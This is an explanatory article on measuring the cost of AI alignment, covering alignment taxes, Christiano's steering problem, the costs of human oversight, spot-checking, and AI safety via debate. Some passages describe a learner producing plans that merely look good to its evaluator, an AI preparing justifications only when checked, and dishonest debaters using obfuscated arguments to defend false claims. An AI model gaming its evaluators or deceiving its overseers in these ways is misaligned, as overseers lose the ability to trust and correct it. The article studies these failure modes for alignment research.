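# Measuring the cost of AI alignment against an equally capable, perfectly helpful system

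## What alignment overhead is and how its size is expressed

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that try to do what their users want. Developers may train a model on human ratings of its answers, run a second program that screens its output for dangerous material, require a person to approve its actions, or use only designs whose inner workings people can read. Any such method is a safety scheme, and nearly all of them make the system slower, more expensive for the developer, or worse at some jobs than it might have been.

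Alignment overhead is the extra resources a system under a safety scheme needs to be as useful as a reference system. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference system. An assistant that takes 130 hours to do a job has a 30% overhead if the reference system takes 100 hours, but no overhead if the reference system also takes 130.

### Two reference systems

One possible reference is an imaginary ideal counterpart, which has the same abilities as the real system and is fully motivated to make the user's project succeed. It needs no supervision, never slants a result to please anyone, and asks questions when that would help. A real system is as useful as its ideal counterpart if, roughly, people could swap it into any project built around the counterpart without much extra expense. The counterpart's abilities must be those available to the developer before applying the alignment scheme.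 Otherwise, a scheme that erased half of a model's knowledge would appear to have no overhead, because the counterpart would lack the same half.

The other reference, the unaligned benchmark, is a system that a competitor might build. It is the most effective system anyone could make from the same inputs (algorithms, data and computing power) with no safety constraint. In the slides *Scalable AI control*, Paul Christiano (2017) started from such a benchmark and asked for an "aligned analog" that would stay aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark as the inputs improved. Christiano was concerned about competition, because developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment if the analog falls short.

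A safety scheme's overhead depends on whether it is measured against the ideal counterpart or the unaligned benchmark. In an invented example, a university group gives an AI assistant a research project that involves reading the literature, running the analyses and writing up the findings. The ideal counterpart would finish in 100 hours. The unaligned benchmark was trained to produce whatever reviewers scored highly, so it writes an impressive draft in 90 hours, but the group then spends 30 more finding and redoing the analyses that were less sound than they looked. The group therefore has a result it can rely on after 120 hours. A third assistant works under a safety scheme that makes it log its reasoning and get approval before each major step, and it needs 132 hours. Its overhead is 32% against the ideal counterpart and 10% against the unaligned benchmark.

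Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 10% is what the group gives up by choosing the safe assistant instead of the available unsafe one. The 32% is how much better the group could do with the same abilities if motivation were no longer a problem. The two figures can differ in sign. A leaner version of the scheme that took 114 hours would have an overhead of −5% against the benchmark and 14% against the ideal counterpart. The overhead against the ideal counterpart cannot fall below zero, because if logging and approval sped the project up, a system with the same abilities that wanted the project to succeed would also log its reasoning and ask for approval.

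Another weakness of the benchmark figure is that it depends on what counts as a finished job. A rival group willing to publish the 90-hour draft as it stands would put the safe assistant's overhead at 47%, and by that group's standard the ideal counterpart is slow too.

### The "alignment tax"

Most of the literature compares aligned systems with some kind of unaligned system and calls the cost an alignment tax or safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, where he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used it for the cost he would incur "if I insist on alignment". In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano's post accompanying the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah defined the tax as "extra technical cost for safety". Shah also pointed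 out that in Christiano's scheme the tax covers only alignment, meaning the work of giving a system the right motivation, and not the work of making it competent.

The phrase has since acquired a narrower use. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021, as a tendency of safety-aligned models to be weaker than raw ones. Researchers now often write it as a subtraction. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) the definition is

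$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ denotes the parameters (the learned numbers) of a language model just after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ denotes the parameters after safety training, and $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D$. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) makes a similar before-and-after comparison for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Its "before" model can already reason, so a three-point tax under this definition is a loss from a different starting point than a three-point tax under the first. An improvement also counts as a negative tax under the first definition but as no tax under the second.

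Negative taxes are common enough to matter. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike (2022) discussed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's own testing page, human judges preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the raw model had worked examples in its prompt. Leike attributed this to pretrained models being hard to use because they are not trying to help. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that alignment work has made nearly all leading models more capable and that the old expectation of a significant tax looks increasingly doubtful. Its example is GPT-4, which it considers far more useful than the base model.

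A commenter on that post replied, correctly it seems, that human feedback trains a model to be both helpful and harmless. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be more capable still, because it would no longer refuse requests. The unaligned benchmark is by definition the *most* effective unconstrained system. A raw pretrained model plainly isn't that, so beating it shows only that some training is better than none. Leike also conceded that the preference figures for InstructGPT leave out content restrictions, which may impose their own tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

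Another commenter noticed that people use the same phrase for separate quantities. One is the average effect of alignment work on how useful AI is. Another is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe AI powerful enough to transform society than to build the nearest dangerous one. The first could be negative today while the second is large and positive.

### Three kinds of cost, and a common unit

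Leike divided alignment taxes into three kinds, according to what the developer loses. A performance tax is a loss of capability, measured by how much lower the more aligned model scores than the unaligned one on a given capability. Development taxes are the effort and money spent aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned well enough to release.

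Leike put rough numbers on the last two. He guessed that InstructGPT's development cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3's had. Collecting data, training and evaluating took about nine months for GPT-3, and reusing data and code had cut that to about three by the time he wrote. He did not expect the saving to last, because more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques, and those will need new infrastructure. Measures of money and time also leave out some of the difficulty of adopting a technique. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts complexity of implementation as part of the safety tax, alongside lost capability. The method it studies adds synthetic documents to the pretraining data and requires no new algorithm or architecture, so a developer can adopt it with little disruption.

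The performance tax is awkward to express because points on a test don't convert directly into anything a developer budgets for. Leike proposed converting them into inference computation, which is the computation a model uses to answer rather than to learn. If the aligned model needs T% more of it to get back to the score Z, the tax is T%. The usual way to use the extra computation is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers to the same question and a scoring method picks the best. In Leike's example, having to sample two answers every time is a 100% tax.

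Leike's next example contains a slip. He wrote that if the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, the tax is 4 × 10% = 40%. On 100 tasks, the unaligned model produces 100 answers. The aligned model produces one answer on each of 90 tasks and four on each of the other 10, which makes 130, so the tax is 30%. In general, sampling n answers on a fraction p of tasks adds p × (n − 1), because the reference system would have produced one of those n answers anyway. Leike's first example follows this rule, giving best-of-2 on every task a tax of 100% rather than the 200% that p × n would give. The 40% is correct only if the model first attempts all 100 tasks once, then discards 10 of those attempts and draws four fresh answers for each. A real system might well work this way, since it often can't identify a hard task until it has produced a poor answer. Scoring the candidates adds further overhead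 that neither figure includes.

Even with the sum corrected, the conversion can give surprising results. Suppose each answer is right with probability $s$, independently of the others, and the scorer always spots a right answer if there is one. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. A model that has dropped from 75% to 50% and one that has dropped from 99% to 90% both need two samples to regain their original scores, so both have a tax of 100%, although the first lost 25 points and the second lost nine. A model that has dropped from 75% to 5% needs 28 samples, a tax of 2,700%. If safety training has removed an ability altogether ($s = 0$), no amount of sampling restores it and the tax has no finite value. Real scorers make mistakes and real samples resemble one another, so these figures are lower bounds on the true tax.

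Two years before Leike's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) drew similar distinctions for AI systems competing with one another. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it is as cheap to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that it can exist as early. These correspond fairly closely to Leike's taxes. A performance tax reduces performance-competitiveness, a development tax reduces cost-competitiveness, and delay reduces date-competitiveness.

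Kokotajlo's and Leike's measures don't correspond exactly, however. Kokotajlo's cost includes the cost of running the system, so a developer who uses extra inference computation to recover lost performance turns a performance problem into a cost problem. Kokotajlo's date covers the whole time until a system exists, while Leike counts time only from when a pretrained model exists. The largest difference is in the reference system. Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, and Kokotajlo compares it with competing systems. Under Leike's measure, a developer can therefore have no alignment tax and still be uncompetitive because its starting model is weak, or have a heavy tax and stay ahead because it has a long lead.

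Kokotajlo's distinctions also show that a single total would hide delay, which can matter more than capability or price. In one of his scenarios, an AI project that reaches a certain level of performance then improves so fast that it gains a decisive advantage. A rival that arrives 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price.

### Three sizes of overhead

How the overhead changes as the work gets bigger matters more than its size on any one task, whatever the unit. If the reference system needs T hours and the system under the scheme needs S hours, the overhead is S/T − 1.

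With an additive overhead the scheme costs a fixed amount *a* however long the task is. Then S = T + a, and the overhead is a/T, which shrinks towards zero as tasks grow. A constant-factor overhead multiplies the reference cost by a modest fixed number *k*, such as 1.1 or 2, and stays at k − 1 throughout. Large-factor overhead covers multiples of ten, a hundred or more, and also any multiple that itself grows with the task or the system. Here is one scheme with a fixed cost and two with fixed multiples, on a short task and a long one:

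| Scheme | Reference task of 10 hours | Reference task of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 hours | 15 hours (50% overhead) | 1,005 hours (0.5%) |
| Multiplies by 1.3 | 13 hours (30%) | 1,300 hours (30%) |
| Multiplies by 100 | 1,000 hours (9,900%) | 100,000 hours (9,900%) |

On the short task, the scheme that adds five hours takes longer than the one that multiplies the time by 1.3. The two schemes take equally long on a task of a little under 17 hours, and on the long task the additive scheme takes 295 fewer hours. The scheme that multiplies the time by 100 would need more than eleven years of continuous running to finish the long task, unless the work can be split among many copies.

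A multiple that grows with task length is harder to spot. For example, a scheme might check each hour's work against the work of every earlier hour, at 36 seconds per comparison. A 10-hour task involves 45 comparisons, which take 27 minutes, an overhead of 4.5%. A 1,000-hour task involves 499,500 comparisons, which take 4,995 hours, an overhead of almost 500%. Anyone who tested this scheme only on short tasks would rank it as having the lowest overhead of the four. For the same reason, a single measurement can't show which class a scheme belongs to. A 10-hour task that takes 13 hours fits a fixed overhead of three hours and a multiple of 1.3 equally well.

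The classes apply to both the growth of AI systems and the length of tasks. Leike thought most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the model's size, which would make it additive. A fixed cost equal to 10% of the cost of one model is only 1% of the cost of a model ten times as expensive. He added that in practice a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, so the share might fall less.

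Real schemes often mix the classes. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) contrasts problems that people solve once, such as noisy signals, which error-correcting codes solved, with ongoing ones like computer security, where each advance in the technology opens new lines of attack. Cotton-Barratt thought the usual case combined a major problem that someone solves with a smaller, permanent investment. In the notation above, that is S = kT + a, with an overhead of (k − 1) + a/T, which falls towards k − 1 as T grows. He measures the ratio of total spending on safety to total spending on capability, and calls a fixed ratio a "constant safety tax". He expected the required ratio to peak at some level of capability and then settle lower. If he is right, an overhead measured on today's systems could understate what the next generation will need, even for a technology that eventually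 needs little spending on safety.

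## Christiano's well-motivated human as the standard of comparison

All of these calculations need a value for T, the cost of the job when the reference system does it. If the reference is a rival's product, someone can measure T by running it. An ideal counterpart isn't available to run, so its T has to come from a definition. That definition goes back to a question the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2014.

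Christiano's steering problem is whether programmers can use software with human-level mental abilities to write a program as useful as a person who has the same abilities and wants to help. The programmers can call on the software but can't look inside it. The full text is available on the reference website Arbital as *The steering problem*.

Christiano thought the abilities don't settle the matter, because usefulness isn't a well-defined task. People can define exactly what it means to predict or plan well, and with unlimited computing power a machine could do either today. But nobody can say exactly what being as useful as possible would involve, and more computing power wouldn't help with that.

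Christiano's example is an AI that runs an academic conference. Its owners could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good or bad, but they have so many different requirements that they might never finish. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it could never do better than them, and it would probably do worse unless someone explained which of their habits matter and why. Or they could tell the AI to maximise their satisfaction with the conference, in which case it would optimise for whatever they measure. A thorough evaluation would make the conference far more expensive, and a shallow one would produce a conference designed to do well in shallow evaluations.

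Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a person who cared about the conference could organise it in 400 hours. The AI also takes 400 hours, and its owners judge its work by what the 300 participants report. Interviewing each participant for an hour adds 300 hours, an overhead of 75%. A five-minute questionnaire adds only 25 hours, or about 6%, but an AI working for questionnaire scores may spend the budget on lunches and neglect the programme. The 6% figure is then too low, because the conference is worse than the one the caring organiser would have run.

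### Hugh and the black boxes

To make the question precise, Christiano picked a particular person, Hugh, and described each ability as a black box, a component that comes with a guarantee about what it does and no information about how. He was most interested in abilities that could serve as building blocks for human-level performance on a very wide range of other tasks. The Arbital text defines three:

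- A question-answerer receives a statement and returns a probability that it is true. It is Hugh-level if its judgments are never *predictably* worse than Hugh's. It may be wrong where Hugh is right, as long as nobody could have said beforehand where that would happen. The statements can be about anything from a presidential election to the output of a computer program.
- An online learner sees a series of labelled examples and guesses the label of the next one. It is Hugh-level if, after any series of examples, its guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's.
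- A reinforcement learner acts in some environment, receives rewards from time to time, and tries to make their total as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less. It is Hugh-level if, whatever it has observed so far, its expected performance from then on is as good as Hugh's.

Hugh has a reasonably powerful computer in all of these comparisons. If the question concerns raw camera data, for instance, he can display it as a picture before he answers.

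Christiano added a fourth box, which he called degenerate, that can run any algorithm in a single step. In a sense this box is Hugh-level at every precisely stated task, but he did not see how to solve the steering problem with it. It could search every possible plan for the conference instantly, but someone would still have to supply the score it uses to choose one. The difficulty therefore can't be a lack of ability.

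### "As useful as Hugh"

Let H be a box that simulates Hugh, or that passes messages to the real Hugh working remotely. Running H takes as long as consulting one of the Hugh-level boxes, and a project may use as many copies of H as it can afford. A program P is as useful as Hugh for some purpose X if people can efficiently transform *every* project that uses H to accomplish X into a new project that uses P. The new project must not take much longer, use much more computation or other resources, involve much more human labour, or have significant additional side effects. If this holds for the tasks people care about most, P is, informally, as useful as Hugh. (An abridged version from 2018, *The Steering Problem*, has "more useful than Hugh" in the definition. That must be a slip, since Hugh would then be more useful than himself.)

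This is what computer scientists call a reduction. One problem reduces to another if there is an efficient way to turn any method for solving the second into a method for solving the first. Multiplication, for example, reduces to squaring, because

$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2}{4}$$

Someone with a machine that can only square numbers can therefore do anything that someone with a multiplying machine can do. Each multiplication takes two squarings and a little extra arithmetic, so the overhead is a factor of about two.

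In Christiano's definition, H corresponds to the multiplying machine and P to the squaring machine. P doesn't have to behave like Hugh. The new project might give P three pages of instructions where the old one gave Hugh a single line, and have a second copy of P check the result, as long as this adds little overhead. The transformation must also work for every project with the purpose X, so a low average overhead isn't enough if there is one kind of conference that P can't run.

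The limits on cost are the most important part of the comparison. Without them, a program that does nothing would be as useful as Hugh for anything people can do on their own, because the new project could ignore the program and hire staff.

The limits are also the vaguest part of the definition, because Christiano put no number on "much more". Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, often count a method as efficient if the resources it uses grow no faster than some fixed power of the original amount. Under that rule, a project that took 100 hours with Hugh could take 100² = 10,000 hours with P and still qualify. Christiano clearly wanted a far tighter limit. But even with a tight limit, such as 1.1 times the original amount, losses can compound. If a project has ten stages, each of which builds the tools for the next, every loss of efficiency carries forward.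 If P needs 1.1 times as many resources as Hugh at each stage, the total comes to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times as many.

The definition also provides no way to weigh the resources on the list against each other. One scheme might double the computation but need no extra people, while another might need no extra computation but an hour of someone's attention every day. Ranking them requires a common measure for computation and attention. The definition also counts the resources needed to use P but not the research that went into writing it, so it leaves out two of Leike's three taxes, development cost and delay.

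Christiano's standard does control for the running time of the abilities themselves, because H takes as long to run as a black box. Any remaining difference between a project that uses H and one that uses P must come from how well P uses Hugh's skill for the user, which is what an alignment overhead is supposed to measure.

### Good motives, and what to do beyond human level

Nothing so far requires Hugh to want to help. Christiano suggested two ways of adding this. The one he considered easier is to require the program to match any human, given black boxes at that human's level. A lazy or dishonest Hugh isn't very useful, so he is easy to match. The requirement is difficult to meet only for the Hughs who would help the project most, and it covers them without anyone having to define good motivation. The alternative is to use the ordinary meaning of "well-motivated", which is that Hugh is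 "motivated to help the user's project succeed". The ideal counterpart follows this second approach. It is easier to picture, since anyone can ask what a keen and competent colleague would do, but it makes the measurement depend on the vague idea of helping.

Both readings compare the boxes with Hugh, but eventually no human will match their abilities. Christiano wanted solutions that keep working as the boxes improve far past human level, which computers had already passed in many domains. He admitted that the requirement is harder to make precise without a human benchmark. For these cases, he asked for systems that work towards their owner's interests and are nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems anyone could build from the same abilities.

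That last condition changes the reference system. The best goal-directed system could have any goal, so it is much closer to the unaligned benchmark than to a cleverer Hugh. People can still imagine a superhuman Hugh, but they can't consult him, even in principle, to see how long he would take.

### From Hugh to a benchmark AI

Christiano made the change openly in his follow-up essay, *Scalable AI control*, which shares its title with his 2017 slides. He still recommended thinking about the steering problem, but he found it imprecise and too reliant on tidy black boxes that might not resemble the abilities developers end up with. He now aimed to minimise how much better AI systems might be at serving some other set of values than at serving ours. Such a gap could open if developers become especially good at building systems that pursue goals that are measurable or simple to write down, and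 human values can't be captured that way.

An example from the essay shows how the gap can widen as AI improves. A user trains a reinforcement learner by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds at a task. If the system becomes better at planning parties than the user, the user can no longer tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, and the system will produce plans that merely look good. By contrast, a system that planned parties to earn money for itself would use all its skill to make them as profitable as possible.

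The other example is a car that learns to drive by imitating people. Human drivers take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, even when they expect them, and the imitator copies the delay. If that delay is 300 milliseconds and a purpose-built system responds in 150, the imitator takes twice as long. Once better technology cuts the purpose-built system's response time to 10 milliseconds, the imitator takes thirty times as long, though its own delay hasn't changed. Imitation therefore has a large-factor overhead in the most important sense, because the multiple grows as technology improves.

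Christiano saw no such gap when he wrote, and he guessed that the progress that actually occurs would turn out to require no work on control. He compared his work to that of a safety engineer at a car company, who gains nothing by assuming that next year's model will already include every sensible precaution.

In his 2017 slides, Christiano treats the gap as a separate problem for each type of AI. He takes one design as the benchmark and looks for its aligned analog. His worked example is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, without building a model of its surroundings. The aligned analog needs a reward function that reflects what people want, which he proposes to build in rounds. A human expert trains a weak agent, for example by demonstrating the task or giving feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, and think for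 longer, to find better decisions than the agent makes alone. Then they repeat the process. The method depends on the expert and the agent, with the extra time, outperforming the agent alone while remaining aligned. The overhead would be the extra thinking, which the slides don't quantify.

A critic pointed out to Christiano that working through one design at a time can miss combinations of designs. Two designs might each have an efficient aligned analog, but a developer might still combine them into something more powerful that has none. Christiano replied that he hoped to handle one, then the other, then the combination, starting with whatever developers seemed most likely to use.

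By 2021, Christiano's work had moved some way from the comparison with Hugh, his well-motivated human. In an interview that year on the podcast AXRP, he defined "intent alignment" as the property that an AI is trying to do what its users want. One reader of the 2018 version of *The Steering Problem* couldn't see why it was included, since the posts around it were about intent alignment. Another answered that it explains why "useful" is so much harder to define than other tasks. *The Steering Problem* also considers how much usefulness is lost in making an AI aligned, which the definition of intent alignment leaves out. An assistant can try as hard as possible to do what its users want and still take twice as long because its designers made it ask permission for everything.

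### A share that falls towards zero

"Nearly as efficient" is about as vague as "much more expensive", but Christiano has since proposed a more precise standard. He would count an alignment strategy as a success if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and run-time overhead shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. This standard includes the cost of research, which his 2014 standard did not.

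If a developer spends R on the unaligned benchmark and an extra A to make an equally capable system aligned, alignment's share of the total is A/(R + A). This share approaches zero exactly when A/R does. An additive overhead keeps A fixed as R grows, so it meets the criterion. A constant-factor overhead makes total spending kR, so A = (k − 1)R and the share is (k − 1)/k at every scale. Such an overhead fails the criterion for any k greater than 1, including 1.01.

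Some growing costs also pass. Christiano had at one point asked for a constant amount of alignment work per research programme, which would have been an additive overhead, and then decided that this was too strong. The sublinear version lets alignment work grow as long as everything else grows faster, as in the second row here:

| Extra spending on alignment (A) | Share when R = 100 | Share when R = 10,000 | Share when R = 1,000,000 |
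|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50 | 33% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 5 × √R | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 1% of R | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Only the last scheme fails the criterion, and it has by far the lowest overhead at the smallest scale. The fixed scheme has less overhead than the last scheme once R exceeds 5,000, and the square-root scheme does only once R exceeds 250,000. A developer with a budget of 10,000 would be right to prefer the last scheme to the square-root scheme, even though the last scheme fails the criterion.

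In the follow-up essay, Christiano wrote that a technique that made future AI systems 1% harder to deploy "would seem great", in a sentence that also mentions a technique needing a constant amount of work for each new problem. Taken literally, the later criterion isn't met by the first technique, because a permanent 1% increase in difficulty is a constant factor.

The two statements are consistent if a vanishing share is sufficient for success but not necessary. Christiano expects society to be able to accept some overhead for alignment, and thinks that coordination becomes harder as the overhead grows. People have to settle how much overhead is too much only for schemes whose share doesn't vanish. An overhead of 1% is acceptable to Christiano and one of 10,000% surely isn't, but he draws no line between them, partly because he thinks it is very hard to predict the size of a large gap.

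### Are real abilities like black boxes?

Christiano anticipated the objection to his boxes that real AI systems might have rich, messy abilities that are easier to use than anything he could define in a paragraph. He replied that nobody could yet name a clearly defined ability that would make the steering problem easy, short of exactly reproducing human behaviour. If the problem is hard for simple abilities, it may well be hard for complicated ones too. He could imagine researchers building a human-level predictor without learning much about how to build useful systems.

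Language models have since partly tested this disagreement. Raw GPT-3 was good at predicting text but hard to use, as Christiano's reply would suggest. But by Leike's estimate, turning it into the more useful InstructGPT cost only a small fraction of what GPT-3 had. For abilities at that level, the optimists about messy systems seem closer to being right. This is weaker evidence about work that human raters can't judge, where Christiano expected the trouble.

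The opposite complaint is that real abilities will be *harder* to work with because they won't come with clean guarantees. The Arbital text largely grants this, saying that many solutions won't apply and that all of them will be incomplete. Christiano argued that some techniques should still carry over, and that researchers can approach realistic conditions gradually, by weakening the guarantees on the boxes or demanding more robust solutions. He also warned that "human-level" might come to refer to lower-level abilities, such as perception or intuition at the level of the human brain. People are built from such parts and often drop an assigned task to pursue their own agendas, so a machine built from similar parts might be just as unpredictable.

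Christiano later reported, in Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, that the problem seemed much easier than he had anticipated. However, his candidate solutions got weaker as the black boxes got more realistic. For a question-answerer, he had a reasonable candidate, but it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For a predictor, he had a promising approach that could be tested thoroughly, but the predictor had to be very powerful. For a reinforcement or supervised learner, the kind of system developers were actually building, he had something "superficially plausible" and little idea whether it would work. A solution for this kind of learner would be the most valuable, since he thought it would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions.

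### Are some values harder to serve?

The gap between serving our values and serving other values has a different weakness as a measure, because some goals may be harder to achieve than others, whoever pursues them. Christiano had earlier imagined autonomous corporations that use human-level black boxes to maximise their own growth. Growth is easy to define and measure, unlike a good education for every child. If an AI makes slower progress on education than the corporation makes on growth, that could be because education is the harder goal. The gap would then be large even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

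Christiano admitted that this is a problem for his definition. He proposed comparing systems on instrumental subgoals, the intermediate aims that are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a growth-maximising corporation and an AI working for a school charity both need money and secure computers, so they can be compared on these subgoals without weighing growth against education. Suppose each starts the year with $1 million, and the corporation ends it with $1.2 million and the AI with $1.14 million. The AI would have needed to start with about $1.053 million to match the corporation, so its overhead on this subgoal is 5.3%.

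Christiano thought that closing the gap on shared subgoals would be very good news, because catastrophic scenarios mostly involve AI systems that fail to pursue those subgoals on people's behalf. That seems right if the worry is that people lose control of the world's resources. But comparing only shared subgoals is an incomplete measure of usefulness, because an AI could be excellent at raising money for the school and poor at judging what the pupils need.

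If the corporation earned its extra $60,000 by deceiving investors, the charity's AI has fallen behind because it wouldn't do the same. Christiano has said of similar cases that if the most efficient action is unethical, the problem isn't really one of AI safety and no method of controlling AI will remove it. The ideal counterpart is a better standard here than the benchmark. A Hugh who wanted the charity to succeed on its own terms wouldn't deceive investors either, so the AI's honesty creates overhead relative to the corporation but not relative to him.

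### Why not have people approve everything?

One apparent way around the problem is to keep every decision in human hands and use AI systems only as tools and assistants. Nobody would then have to build a machine with Hugh's motives, because Hugh or someone like him would always be in charge. In the Arbital text, Christiano calls this approach appropriate while AI systems remain relatively limited, but he objects to the disadvantages it would have later.

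Part of the cost comes from the number of machines each person must oversee. Christiano imagines a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion human-level machines, which is between a thousand and a million machines each. If every machine makes one decision a minute, an overseer has 0.06 seconds per decision with a thousand machines and 60 microseconds with a million.

The same holds when overhead is measured in money, because Christiano expects human wages to be orders of magnitude above the running costs of machines. If a person earns $50 an hour and a machine costs five cents an hour to run, one minute of review for each hour of machine work costs 83 cents, an overhead of almost 1,700%. If the machine's running cost falls to half a cent an hour, the overhead rises to almost 17,000%. Human approval therefore multiplies the total cost by a large factor, and that factor grows as machines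 get cheaper to run, even if the amount of approval stays the same.

A task's speed and complexity can also make it harder to oversee. Engineers can't review individual Google searches without making them uselessly slow. A physics undergraduate in charge of world-class physicists may be unable to follow their reasoning, however much time they have.

Christiano thought these problems were worst for decisions about how to think. Before it produces a plan, a capable system has to decide what information to look for, which questions to take first and how much computation to give each one. If a person must approve every such decision, the system isn't even as useful as a black box that outputs good plans. Exempting these decisions from approval would leave much of the work unsupervised.

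These are arguments against approving *every* decision, and Christiano's later proposals rely on checking very few. If a check takes 100 times the resources of the decision it covers, and people check one decision in 10,000, the overhead is 100/10,000, or 1%. But rare checks protect the user only if no single unchecked decision can do irreparable harm. The stocktaking on Arbital lists this among its "nice" assumptions: either the system makes very few errors after an early period, or there is no small set of "make or break" decisions.

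A critic doubted the 1% for another reason. An AI that might be checked has to work out what its overseer would think of each action, the critic argued, so it does extra work on all 10,000 decisions. Christiano replied that the AI could act first and prepare its justification only when a check came. That would avoid the extra work as long as the most efficient plans are also plans that the AI could justify to its overseer afterwards. He agreed that whether this holds is a key question for the scheme.

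## Debate between AI systems: overhead proved as a theorem

Debate is a training scheme that uses a second AI system to find the decision worth checking, because random checks waste most of an overseer's time on decisions that are nearly all fine. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets it up as a game. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks whichever of them made the most useful true statements. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes both systems towards whatever wins.

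In one example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare beaches, prices and weather, because each debater raises only the point most likely to win.

The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that trained debaters would be about as strong as AI systems trained without safety measures. They admitted that a model might need to be larger to win debates than to know the answers, in which case debate would produce weaker systems.

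### Counting the cost of an argument

Computer scientists can define this loss exactly by treating the debaters as algorithms and counting their steps. If finding the answer takes T steps, and an honest debater needs H steps to win against any opponent, the overhead is H/T − 1. The ideal counterpart would need only T steps, because people could trust its answer without a debate.

In an invented example, Alice goes through 1,024 expense claims, decides whether each is allowable, and adds the allowable ones to a running total. Each claim is one step, so T = 1,024. She announces a final total that is £500 too high, and Bob disputes it. Alice must then give her total after 512 claims, which Bob, who has worked through the same claims, compares with his own. If her figure is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half; otherwise, the mistake is in the second. Bob names the half, Alice gives her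 total at the middle of it, and they repeat this with smaller and smaller sections. After ten rounds, one claim remains, with an undisputed total before it and a wrong one after it. The judge looks at that claim and does one addition.

| | 1,024 claims | 1,048,576 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater, on either side | 1,024 steps | 1,048,576 steps |
| Dishonest Alice, at the least | 11 invented totals | 21 invented totals |
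| Judge | 1 claim | 1 claim |

Lying takes much less computation than rebutting the lie, but this does no harm as long as the rebuttal takes no more than doing the task. The honest debater's overhead is zero. Both debaters have to run, however, so the total is 2,048 steps, a constant-factor overhead of 100% at any length. The judge adds only a fixed amount of work, because it checks one claim however many there are. Irving and colleagues would run the second debater only during training, since the trained system can then answer without a debate.

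They used this halving method to illustrate their main theorem, which covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question (growing no faster than some fixed power of that length), even if the time needed grows exponentially. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so the theorem sets no upper limit on the honest side's overhead.

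One of the paper's examples has a higher overhead than the expense claims. Alice says how many primes there are below $2^n$, and Bob disputes it by halving the range. The best algorithm the paper cites takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, far fewer than testing every number, but it doesn't produce a running total. Alice may therefore have to run it again for each new midpoint, up to n times. For 100-bit numbers, that could multiply her work by about 100. Overhead arises whenever the quick way to find an answer differs from the way people can check it.

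Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, so the honest one, which could see the whole digit, ran 30,000 simulations per debate. A trained debater could presumably choose faster than this brute-force search.

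### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, but neither side could find the flaw.

One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses a very large number that a quick test shows isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and no known method does that in a feasible time. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics arguments, because those looked much like honest ones.

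They also gave a general method, in formal logic, for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then splits each of them in the same way. After 20 levels the argument has 1,048,576 end points, one of which is false. The debate follows only one branch, so the dishonest debater has to state just two claims at each level, or 40 in all. An honest opponent who picks a branch at random each time has about one chance in a million of reaching the false end point.

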